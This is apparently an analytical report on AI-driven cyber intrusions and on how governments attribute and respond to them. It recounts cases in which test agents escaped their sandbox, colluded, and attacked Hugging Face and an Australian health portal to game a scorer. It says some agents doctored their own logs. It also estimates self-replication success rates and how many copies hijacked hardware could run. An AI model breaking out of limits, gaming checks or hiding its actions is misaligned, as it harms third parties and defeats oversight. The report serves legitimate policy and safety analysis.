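The NSA issued its warning because AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and stored data secret. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that these discoveries affect some systems now in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones.

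The government has not published the discoveries or named the companies. Anthropic had published a theoretical result about encryption that week, but a US official said the warning concerned a different result, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The agencies' wording could still describe either an immediate but narrow threat or a widespread one that is some years away.

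CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. That makes an unpublished mathematical method for breaking encryption worth stealing even if nobody can use it yet. The method might fit in a short document, so limits on outgoing data that would delay the theft of a model for years would not stop it. Such a theft would resemble the loss of EternalBlue more than the loss of a model. The most direct result would be spying, although a government that suddenly doubted the secrecy of its military communications might become much more nervous in a crisis.

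### Models that copy themselves to other machines

To spread without human help, a model has to break into another machine, copy its weights there and run them. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that models in AISI's tests were quickly getting better at replicating themselves. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, later tested the whole sequence in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Success rates ranged from 6 to 81 percent, depending on the model.

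Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, but it was copying an open-weight model, not itself. Anthropic does not give Claude access to its own weights. A thief could remove that obstacle by storing the stolen weights where the agent can reach them, but a leading model's weights would be much larger than those copied in the test and would take longer to move.

Palisade had also prepared the targets so that each had a security flaw and could run the copy. The experiment therefore shows that models can carry out every step when they can reach a suitable machine, but not how often they would find one on the internet or how long a copy would survive before the owner noticed.

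Those two unknowns determine whether the copies multiply. The number of copies grows only if each one makes more than one other, on average, before someone removes it. If one in 1,000 (an invented figure) of the machines a copy examines had both a usable flaw and enough computing power, and the copy succeeded on 81 percent of those, it would have to examine more than 1,200 machines, on average, to replace itself. An automated attacker could do that quickly, but examining so many machines would make it easier to detect.

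### How many copies hijacked machines could run

In 2023, Steinhardt estimated how much computing power such copies would need. He assumed that a model performs 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations for each token, or fragment of text, and that a useful copy produces four tokens a second. Each copy then needs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so machines capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second could run 2,500 copies.

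That works if the machines have fast connections to one another. Home computers would have to split each copy among them and spend most of their time waiting for data, so Steinhardt allowed for a thousandfold loss of efficiency. Running the same 2,500 copies would then take 10²¹ operations a second.

An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the first figure corresponds to about 1,000 of them. A good gaming computer performs about a tenth as many, so the second figure corresponds to about ten million gaming computers. That is more than 40 times the number of machines that WannaCry infected, and most of those were probably much less powerful.

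Steinhardt's estimate of the computation needed per token now looks too high. A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token, so his figure implies a model with 50 trillion parameters. That is about six times Lambert's guess for Mythos and 50 times the size of the largest open-weight models. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation further.

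But his speed may be too low for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours, or about 1,300 tokens a second. At four tokens a second, the same run would take seven months. The table shows how many copies could run on 10¹⁸ operations a second at each speed, assuming the machines work at full efficiency.

| Size of model | Operations per token | Copies at 4 tokens a second | Copies at 1,300 tokens a second |
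|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's assumption | 10¹⁴ | 2,500 | 8 |
| 8 trillion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 15,600 | 48 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2 × 10¹² | 125,000 | 385 |

The last column probably understates what an attacker could do. Much of the 73.1 million is likely text that the model reread as it worked, which takes less computing than new text. Even so, thousands of slow copies would not amount to thousands of capable hackers. Tokens have become cheaper since 2023, which makes the scenario easier to carry out, but a difficult intrusion takes so many of them that much of the gain is lost.

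The thousandfold loss occurs only when the model has to be split across machines. A model small enough for one machine avoids it, and the University of Toronto's test worm ran its models on the computers it infected. But such a model is likely to be worse at hacking, so an attacker who relies on home computers has to choose between a weaker model and one that runs extremely slowly.

Hijacked data centres are therefore more likely to host a leading model. An attacker would need about 1,000 good chips with fast connections, or fewer for a small number of copies, and would not have to infect millions of home computers. Hultquist reported that criminal and state-linked groups already install their own models on servers that companies rent. A state with its own data centres would not need to hijack any, and a gang could rent some of the machines under false names.

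The owner of a data centre who notices the hijacking can also cut off all the chips within minutes, whereas nobody can shut down ten million home computers that quickly. The model would have to keep finding new hosts faster than it lost old ones. If one of those hosts is in a country that is slow to act, the victim may suspect that country's government of protecting the attacker.

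## Real intrusions carried out by AI models

The victim of a real intrusion has to work out which model carried it out and who told it to, whereas researchers who simulate an attack already know both. In some cases from 2025 and 2026, hackers directed the model. In others, a developer's own agents broke into somebody else's computers during a test or a research task, and no person had chosen the victim.

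### People directing a model

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which it published on 13 November, describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and reports that some of the intrusions succeeded.

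Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions. That percentage is hard to interpret because counting steps makes the model's share look large. Software gets through many small steps quickly, while choosing the 30 targets takes few steps but determines who gets hurt. Claude also made mistakes that people had to catch, such as reporting login details that did not work. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has some interest in describing the model as powerful.

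The accusation also rests largely on Anthropic's word. The company said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not publish its evidence. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues hacking groups and their methods, uses the weaker phrase "likely China nexus", which could include hackers with looser ties to the government. Anthropic took about two months to accuse a state publicly, whereas the US and Britain took more than seven months after each of the 2017 worms. But a company can accuse a state without having to decide how to respond. Anthropic banned the accounts and added defences against similar attacks, and no government is known to have retaliated.

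Anthropic caught this campaign because the hackers were running the model on its servers. If they had run stolen weights on other machines, the victims would have been the first able to notice, and they would have seen the intrusions but not the instructions the hackers gave the model.

By November 2026, security companies were regularly finding hackers who used AI to launch scores of intrusions at once, according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). When such hackers work for a state, blame still depends on who gave the orders, even if a model wrote most of the commands.

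### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the hosting platform Hugging Face without anyone ordering them to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to find and exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards reduced. Most of the agents' activity came from a model that OpenAI used only for internal research and had trained to be unusually persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software service.

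The table combines the dates in OpenAI's technical report with those in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Gets an alert about agents probing its research network, links it to the test, and lets the test continue |
| 5 July | | Finds that agents have taken control of the internal service, and takes it offline |
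| 7 July | | Resumes hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into its production systems | Does not know |
| 16 July | Announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system | |
| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its own data |
| 19 July | | Gets a new alert and sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | Confirms that the two companies' evidence matches | Finds Hugging Face login details among files its agents had stored |
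| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The match depended on both companies sharing what they had. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and an account on an outside storage service. OpenAI found stolen login details in that account, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Neither company's evidence would have been conclusive alone. An outside attacker could have hijacked OpenAI's server, or left its name behind to mislead people.

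Hugging Face's first announcement shows how much a competent victim can work out without such help. The company correctly concluded that AI agents had run the whole intrusion, but it did not know which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model without any. The intrusion actually came from a developer's own test, a possibility the company had not raised. Hugging Face named no state and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

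The attack had features an investigator might associate with a state. It lasted for days, including a weekend, and used previously unknown flaws. Hundreds of participants shared tools and divided up the work, and they encrypted some of the data they took before moving it. A criminal gang could also do all of this, but none of it suggests that the attack was an accident.

OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents partly because it was testing them for hacking. Such tests are expected to trigger alerts about agents attacking a network, so responders did not treat the June alert as an emergency. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI apparently learned of the outside break-in only when the victim announced it (Fortune, 2026). If a government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its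 models were responsible, an employee could have honestly answered that there was no evidence of it.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour, with access to more than a thousand transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

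Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the set-up, so they looked for a way to make the test's automated scorer accept a false solution. Some thought Hugging Face might have records of other runs that would reveal how the scorer worked, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was the main reason for the attack. Hugging Face had interpreted the evidence slightly differently. Its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the answers.

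Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions but did not have the text in which they reasoned about what to do next, which only OpenAI could see. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents described the attack in that text as unethical and outside their task, but joined it to help the others. So the attack was neither ordered nor a simple malfunction, and most governments have no ready category for something in between.

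Even the developer's records are not fully reliable, because the agents tried to alter the logs of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers checked contained at least one command that an agent had successfully disguised. These changes were minor, and the agents meant them to fool the scorer, not people. The researchers did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the researchers' report, though the researchers say no unmarked removal affected their conclusions.

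### Damage and response

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and copied four private code repositories and some private data. Less than 13 hours after getting into the first of these servers, they had administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public. One of its employees, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The attack's effects were closer to spying than to sabotage, although agents with that much access could probably have done far more damage.

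Officials treated the incident as a company's failure. A coalition of 15 US states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 16 November California sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), citing NBC News, reports that the complaint alleges the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and made only 27 of those cases public. The complaint also alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage. Because both companies are American, their dispute could go to American courts without involving another government.

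### The Australian health portal

An earlier intrusion by another OpenAI agent affected a foreign government. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), the agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened files that were not meant for the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November.

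By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach during a review of billions of earlier runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security problems. Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, saw the message for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September and informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September, Australian time.

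Australia went 83 days without knowing about the intrusion, and OpenAI had known for at least 29 of them. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that he attributed the delay to OpenAI wanting to understand the facts before contacting anyone. He called the breach "not super-sophisticated", but nobody in the government had noticed it.

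The long silence did reduce the risk of a mistaken accusation, which is highest after a victim notices an attack and before it learns who was responsible. Australia had no such period because it learned of the intrusion and the culprit from the same email. Hugging Face did, but it lasted only a few days.

OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and Services Australia rated the impact as low. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, as calling the incident "relatively minor". Albanese seemed at least as angry about the delay as about the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that he complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that a task force would examine whether anyone had committed a crime. The government was also considering requiring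 companies to report such incidents, and planned an AI safety law for 2027.

These measures concern OpenAI and Australia's own laws. None treats the breach as an act of the United States, because Australia had no reason to think that an ally had ordered a break-in to read health statistics. There was already some friction between the two countries. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) notes that Australia's new rules for social media companies had annoyed both those companies and Washington.

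Australian officials also had to revise the first account. When the government announced the breach, Marles said that the agent's contact with three other sites, including one belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, looked "entirely normal". The documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

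The emails also show how much the officials cared about timing. On 18 September, a ministerial adviser worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, because it had just disclosed six other incidents overseas. A senior security official planned to ask the company to say nothing publicly unless both sides agreed.

### Other breaches by developers' own models

In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also been active on US government websites. *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that the sites belonged to the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education. News outlets differ in how serious they make the activity sound. Moon's headline uses "infiltrated", CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026) uses the milder "accessed", and SecurityWeek's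 *OpenAI Says Its Models Engaged With US Government Websites* (2026), the mildest of the three, reports that the agents interacted with the sites in unexpected ways.

Other developers have had similar problems. Anthropic has acknowledged the three incidents in which Claude models got into real computers during testing. Google's Gemini reportedly entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May 2026, but the details are uncertain because the source is a brief Ukrainian news item, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*.

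By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. It was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data, using about 7,000 specialised processors. A small developer could not afford such a search, and a thief running a stolen model would not want to carry one out.

The known cases are also a biased sample. Most became public because a developer looked for them and reported what it found. This makes disclosure seem to work better than it does, because a breach that the developer never found, or chose to hide, would become public only if the victim traced it independently. If California's count is right, the public had heard about only a third of OpenAI's losses of control.

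### A week of outages with no attacker

A government can also suspect a foreign attack when none has occurred. A technical failure hit the United States every weekday from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November 2026. The Korea Times lists outages at Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the NSA, as well as the longest nationwide halt to air travel since the attacks of 11 September 2001. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) describes fears in both parties that foreign adversaries were secretly responsible.

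On 18 November, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told a congressional committee that these were separate failures caused by maintenance and technical changes. Officials traced the halt in air travel to a router installation in Arkansas. The FBI had been involved from the first day and had found no malicious activity. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) said the same.

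AI may still have contributed indirectly. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Admin Rules Out Cyberattack in Recent Technology Outage Series* quotes Clayton explaining that many institutions were fixing newly identified flaws at the same time, and that some systems did not restart properly afterwards. Officials at the hearing also mentioned emerging AI capabilities among the causes. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than before, the rush to fix them may cause more such failures, some of which will look like attacks.

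Clayton was confident partly because his staff knew the signs of a state-sponsored attack and had not found them. Those signs come from past attacks, mostly by people, and an unfamiliar AI system might leave different ones. This kind of all-clear may therefore become less reliable, though that is no reason to doubt the router explanation.

The episode is mildly reassuring about the risk of misplaced blame. At the same hearing, Clayton said that threats from Iran had substantially increased, so the government had an obvious suspect. He did not connect Iran with the outages, and the administration ruled out an attack within a week of the first failure. Waiting might have been harder if the failures had killed people or shut down a military base.

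### How the same facts would read between rivals

There is no publicly known case of a developer in one state losing control of an agent that then broke into a rival state's government systems, so how such a case would unfold can only be inferred. In a hypothetical case, an American company's agent might enter a Chinese health ministry's portal the way OpenAI's agent entered Medicare's, and Chinese investigators might notice within a week.

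They would see a capable intruder operating from an American company's machines. If they asked the company, it might deny responsibility in good faith, as OpenAI could have done on 17 July. When the company later discovered and admitted the truth, its denial would look like a lie. If it took a month to check the facts, it would look as if it had been preparing a story, and each correction to its first account would make the rest harder to believe.

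Sharing evidence would be harder as well. Hugging Face and OpenAI solved their case by comparing stolen login details and server names. A Chinese ministry that did the same would reveal to an American company what its monitoring had caught and, by omission, what it had missed. The company's best evidence of innocence would be a record of the agent's reasoning, showing that it was only working to finish its task. But a company could fabricate that record afterward, and the OpenAI agents' attempts to doctor their own logs would give a suspicious reader another reason to dismiss it.

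There are also reasons to expect calm. Rival states spy on each other all the time, and the theft of a few health statistics would hardly justify a crisis. An intelligence service would also be unlikely to work openly from a well-known company's machines. The earlier disclosures would help too. Agents had already strayed into the websites of the US Commerce Department and an allied government, and Washington had no apparent reason to order either intrusion, so agents could evidently stray into a Chinese ministry without orders as well.

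The same record, though, makes it easier for a state caught spying to blame a stray AI agent, because the victim knows that such intrusions happen. If governments use this excuse often, they will find it harder to believe a company that truthfully blames a stray agent.

An intrusion by a leaked model would be much harder to resolve than the 2026 cases. OpenAI had the logs and had reasons to admit its role, including pressure from customers and regulators, but someone running stolen weights might have no such reasons. The original developer might recognise its model's typical behaviour in the victim's evidence, but it could not show who had been running the model.

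## Exercises in which officials face an AI cyber crisis

Since 2025, several organisations have held tabletop exercises about cyberattacks that involve AI. There is no public record of an AI intrusion that killed people or set two states against each other, but the exercises offer some evidence of how governments might respond to one.

RAND has run the longest series, using a method it calls "The Day After". After using the method to study nuclear proliferation, RAND applied it in the 1990s to attacks on information systems. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes six sessions in which national security officials and industry representatives faced a conflict between the United States and Iran over Saudi Arabia. The current series covers hypothetical steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

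### An attack with several suspects

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of one exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in emergencies. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

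The 50 participants were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while the third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

The crisis begins with a cyberattack that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. It has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and the systems that control water and power. Intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world, and the committee has to recommend a response even though the agencies can't say who is responsible.

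What players wanted to do depended on whom they suspected.

| Suspect | Preferred response | Role for China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act forcefully to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| An uncontrolled AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads further | Essential partner |

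The players saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Chinese officials to cooperate closely on network security. If it guessed wrong, it could start a conflict with a country whose help it urgently needed.

Uncertainty about the culprit was a reason to wait for better evidence, but waiting was also risky. Players in every run worried about further attacks, and said that not knowing whether more were coming would make them favour more aggressive action. They would also accept preventive measures that were themselves harmful.

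Note-takers recorded the discussions, and RAND analysts then picked out the questions on which decisions seemed to depend. The results show that players would have regarded such an attack by China as an act of war. Smith and colleagues don't report how many players suspected China, or how many would have used force before anyone confirmed that suspicion.

The players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These measures are attractive early in a crisis because they would limit the damage without accusing anyone.

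In every run of the exercise, players questioned whether the government could shut down so many machines, or even identify which ones were most at risk. Private companies, some of them abroad, build and operate the machines, and a remote off switch might fail if the attacker already controls the machine. Players wanted to know which installations to disconnect first, but fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

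### What changes when the AI is identified

The second half of the exercise is set a week later, when investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computers worldwide and taken control of factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

All four groups now considered international cooperation vital, including with China, and thought a private channel to Beijing would have helped if set up beforehand. But they also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis. It might be difficult to do both. If the United States sent ships towards Taiwan as a warning, Beijing could conclude that the United States was itself exploiting the crisis.

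Every group wanted to attack the agents as well, though players were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over an area. Using such a weapon on a data centre abroad could start a conflict with the host country, even if nobody held its government responsible.

Players discussed the public's role in two runs, and in both they disagreed about it. Some thought the threat might justify asking civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, while others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Players in one run also noted that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks the government would use to coordinate any such effort.

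Knowing that AI agents had carried out the attack didn't settle who was to blame either. Players still wanted to know who had built or owned the agents and whether the attack was an accident. The scenario doesn't say where the agents came from, so the groups never had to decide how to respond to a state that had stolen a model or one whose company had let it escape, though both decisions would be central after a leak.

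The scenario also gives players a certainty that real officials might not have, because their own government tells them within a week that the culprit is an AI. In a real crisis, that explanation might come from Beijing, and the committee would have to decide whether to believe it.

### A rival with a sudden advantage

A second RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, begins with a Chinese success in defending computers. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, reports that RAND ran the exercise six times in 2025. RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some sessions, former senior national security officials again played the Principals Committee.

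American intelligence discovers that China has an AI system called LING MAO, which can analyse, write and repair code. As China puts it into use, the United States starts losing access to Chinese networks its spies have been inside for years, because LING MAO is fixing the flaws they relied on.

Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications. Others cripple systems in Taiwan just before a typhoon that threatens its chip production. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. The Chinese government may have ordered the attacks, LING MAO may have escaped its operators' control, or someone else may be exploiting the confusion.

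Many players favoured aggressive action. They proposed sabotaging LING MAO or using any remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". They feared a lasting shift in the balance of power and thought preventing it could justify the risk of Chinese retaliation.

The players were therefore willing to escalate partly because China had fixed its own computers. Beijing would see those fixes as purely defensive and American sabotage in response as an unprovoked attack. Chinese officials might see Anthropic's Project Glasswing much as the players saw LING MAO, since it may remove flaws that Chinese spies depend on.

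The dangers in the two exercises have different remedies. Quick and reliable attribution would have prevented the worst mistake in Robot Insurgency, a confrontation with China, which was innocent. It would have helped less in Cyber Surprise, where the Americans already knew who had the superior model. Proof that Beijing had ordered the attacks would probably have made the players keener to act, and they would have been just as worried about their lost access even if Beijing had been cleared.

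Better intelligence about LING MAO might calm such a crisis if it showed that China's lead was small or temporary. The players knew little about what the model could do and had no reliable information about how far comparable American models had progressed, so they couldn't judge how large China's lead was or how soon it might end.

However, the exercise doesn't isolate the effect of fearing a rival's advantage. The players faced damaging attacks on their own country as well as news of a superior Chinese system, and it is unclear from the published account how much each contributed to their aggression. A version in which LING MAO fixed flaws but nobody attacked the United States would be a better test of that fear's effect.

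Another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), gives some independent support. Players disagreed about how much time they had to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a decisive advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures to carry it out. The responses the players wanted therefore depended partly on their beliefs about a system that doesn't exist and that they defined in different ways.

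In the scenarios, a model usually gets out first and a crisis follows, but in Cyber Surprise the proposal to obtain LING MAO comes after the crisis. The crisis gives a government a reason to steal the model, much as China's fear of falling behind does in *AI 2027*. A successful theft might reduce the danger by making the two sides more evenly matched, unless the victim noticed it and retaliated.

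A public leak of LING MAO's weights might make a preventive strike less likely, because China would lose its exclusive advantage and the argument for striking quickly would be weaker. But many more groups could then carry out the kind of attacks that players in Robot Insurgency struggled to attribute, which might make a mistaken accusation more likely.

### When players say they are at war

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has tested more directly what officials regard as war. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, September 2025) describes three games set in 2027. Experts from government, industry, universities and think tanks played members of the Principals Committee after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. The attackers were human hackers, but the players faced the same problems of deciding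 whom to blame and how to respond. At the end of each game, the researchers asked whether the country was at war.

| | Russia game | China game | Iran game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Electricity grid in winter | Chicago water plant | Hoover Dam |
| Deaths | A few, indirectly | Tens, with thousands poisoned | Thousands |
| Confidence in the culprit | Very low | Low | High |
| Wider crisis | Renewed fighting in Ukraine | Blockade of Taiwan and disrupted US military communications | Renewed regional fighting |
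| Players who said "at war" | 6 of 10 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 9 |

Most players said yes in every game, including the one where American intelligence agencies hadn't yet concluded who was responsible. In the Russia game, one private security firm blamed Moscow and another blamed activist hackers who might be in Romania. Some players were willing to accuse Russia publicly and start retaliating anyway. Others thought they could do little without a firm attribution, partly because allies would want evidence before supporting the use of force.

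Players who said the country was at war did not always want military strikes. In the Iran game, players immediately called for strikes, and some proposed sinking the Iranian navy or removing the regime. In the Russia game, they considered attacking Russian mercenaries in Africa, moving an aircraft carrier group or sending more troops to Poland. One player opposed even moving forces, fearing a miscalculation. Players in the Russia and China games repeatedly said they needed to avoid a third world war.

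The China result is also hard to apply to an isolated attack. For most players, the blockade, the disrupted communications and the poisoned water together amounted to war, but the players didn't seem to think any one of them would have done so alone. They mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago only 11 times. How a state interprets a cyberattack during a crisis can thus depend on what else is happening, which supports the idea that a leaked model is more dangerous when two states are already close to fighting.

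These games can't establish whether the number of deaths, the strength of the evidence or the enemy's power mattered most, because the attack with the most deaths also had the clearest culprit, and that culprit was the weakest of the three countries. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose 30 to 40 more games to separate the factors.

Most players in all three games told the researchers that the attacker's intentions didn't matter. This is worrying for a leak, because a government whose model had escaped would want its rival to care that it meant no harm. The players in Robot Insurgency did want to know whether an attack was accidental. The two groups may have differed because the CSIS scenarios mostly had players consider what a state hoped to achieve by attacking, whereas an escaped model raises the question of whether any state chose to attack.

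The players also learned they couldn't quickly retaliate with a cyberattack of their own. In the Russia game, the cyber experts said the United States had no operation against Russian infrastructure ready, and that preparing one would probably take weeks. Many players thought a cyber response would be ineffective anyway, or that the American public wouldn't see it. A government in that position has to choose between waiting and using more visible kinds of force.

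A model capable of hacking might shorten the weeks needed to prepare cyber retaliation. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed less than a day for AISI's hardest simulated network, although that test didn't require learning about a real foreign power grid or getting political approval. Faster cyber retaliation could be safer than an air strike, but it would also leave investigators less time to correct a mistake.

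### Criminals using a government-backed model

RAND's European exercises come closest to simulating the release of a dangerous model. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of their country's cabinet.

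In one exercise, criminals are carrying out many cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has public funding and political support. In the second half, another company releases an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but it has no similar way to limit the use of a model that anyone can download.

The officials first struggled to decide whether they faced a national crisis or just an unusually busy period for the police and the cybersecurity agencies, which took time they could have spent responding. Shamir and colleagues therefore recommend agreeing beforehand on thresholds at which an AI incident becomes a national crisis. Officials also had no independent way to judge how dangerous FlowGPT was and had to rely on its developer. Acting against that developer would have meant admitting that the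 government had backed the wrong project.

Participants discussed whether to share information about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Wider sharing might help a rival state understand that criminals were responsible, but it could also reveal which systems were vulnerable. None of the main issues in RAND's summary concerns retaliation against another country. This is only weak support for ChinaTalk's open-publication path, because the scenario specified that the attackers were criminals and the first model was domestic.

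Declaring a national crisis once a set threshold is crossed can release money and bring the right people together before anyone knows who is responsible. A threshold for retaliation might deter some attackers, but it could also commit a government to retaliating on poor evidence. Attackers who knew the threshold could stay just below it, and it wouldn't deter an escaped model.

The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from AI, held a workshop in Washington on 17 July 2025 that reached related conclusions without simulating a crisis. The federation's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises the discussion among about 50 experts. Participants regarded the theft of model weights as a geopolitical risk as well as a problem for companies. Several argued that a stolen model could help even a country whose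 own AI was nearly as good, and could give dangerous abilities to groups unable to train such a model themselves.

The experts broadly agreed that AI had so far improved attackers' existing methods without transforming them. That judgment is out of date, because they met two months before Anthropic noticed the GTG-1002 campaign and a year before the attack on Hugging Face. Their concern about how little governments know has held up better. Most of the people who understand the strongest models work for a few companies, and the officials responsible for managing a crisis depend on what those companies choose to disclose. The players in Cyber Surprise had the same problem when they tried to compare LING MAO with American models.

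The federation recommends planning for AI cyber crises and holding exercises that include attacks by autonomous agents. It also suggests talks with allies and competitors about the most dangerous possibilities, such as losing control of a model or attacks on critical infrastructure. It notes that the participants didn't necessarily endorse these proposals.

### Exercises with an AI player

On 21 July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives played the US government in a game against an AI agent playing the Chinese government. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the game, which is named after the agent. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, the members examined what would happen if China obtained AI as capable as Claude Mythos.

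The scenario is set in summer 2027, when China is holding a huge military exercise that in effect cuts Taiwan off. American officials can't tell whether it is a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Each side divides a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that plans shipments. A side wins a target by placing at least three more tokens on it than its opponent does.

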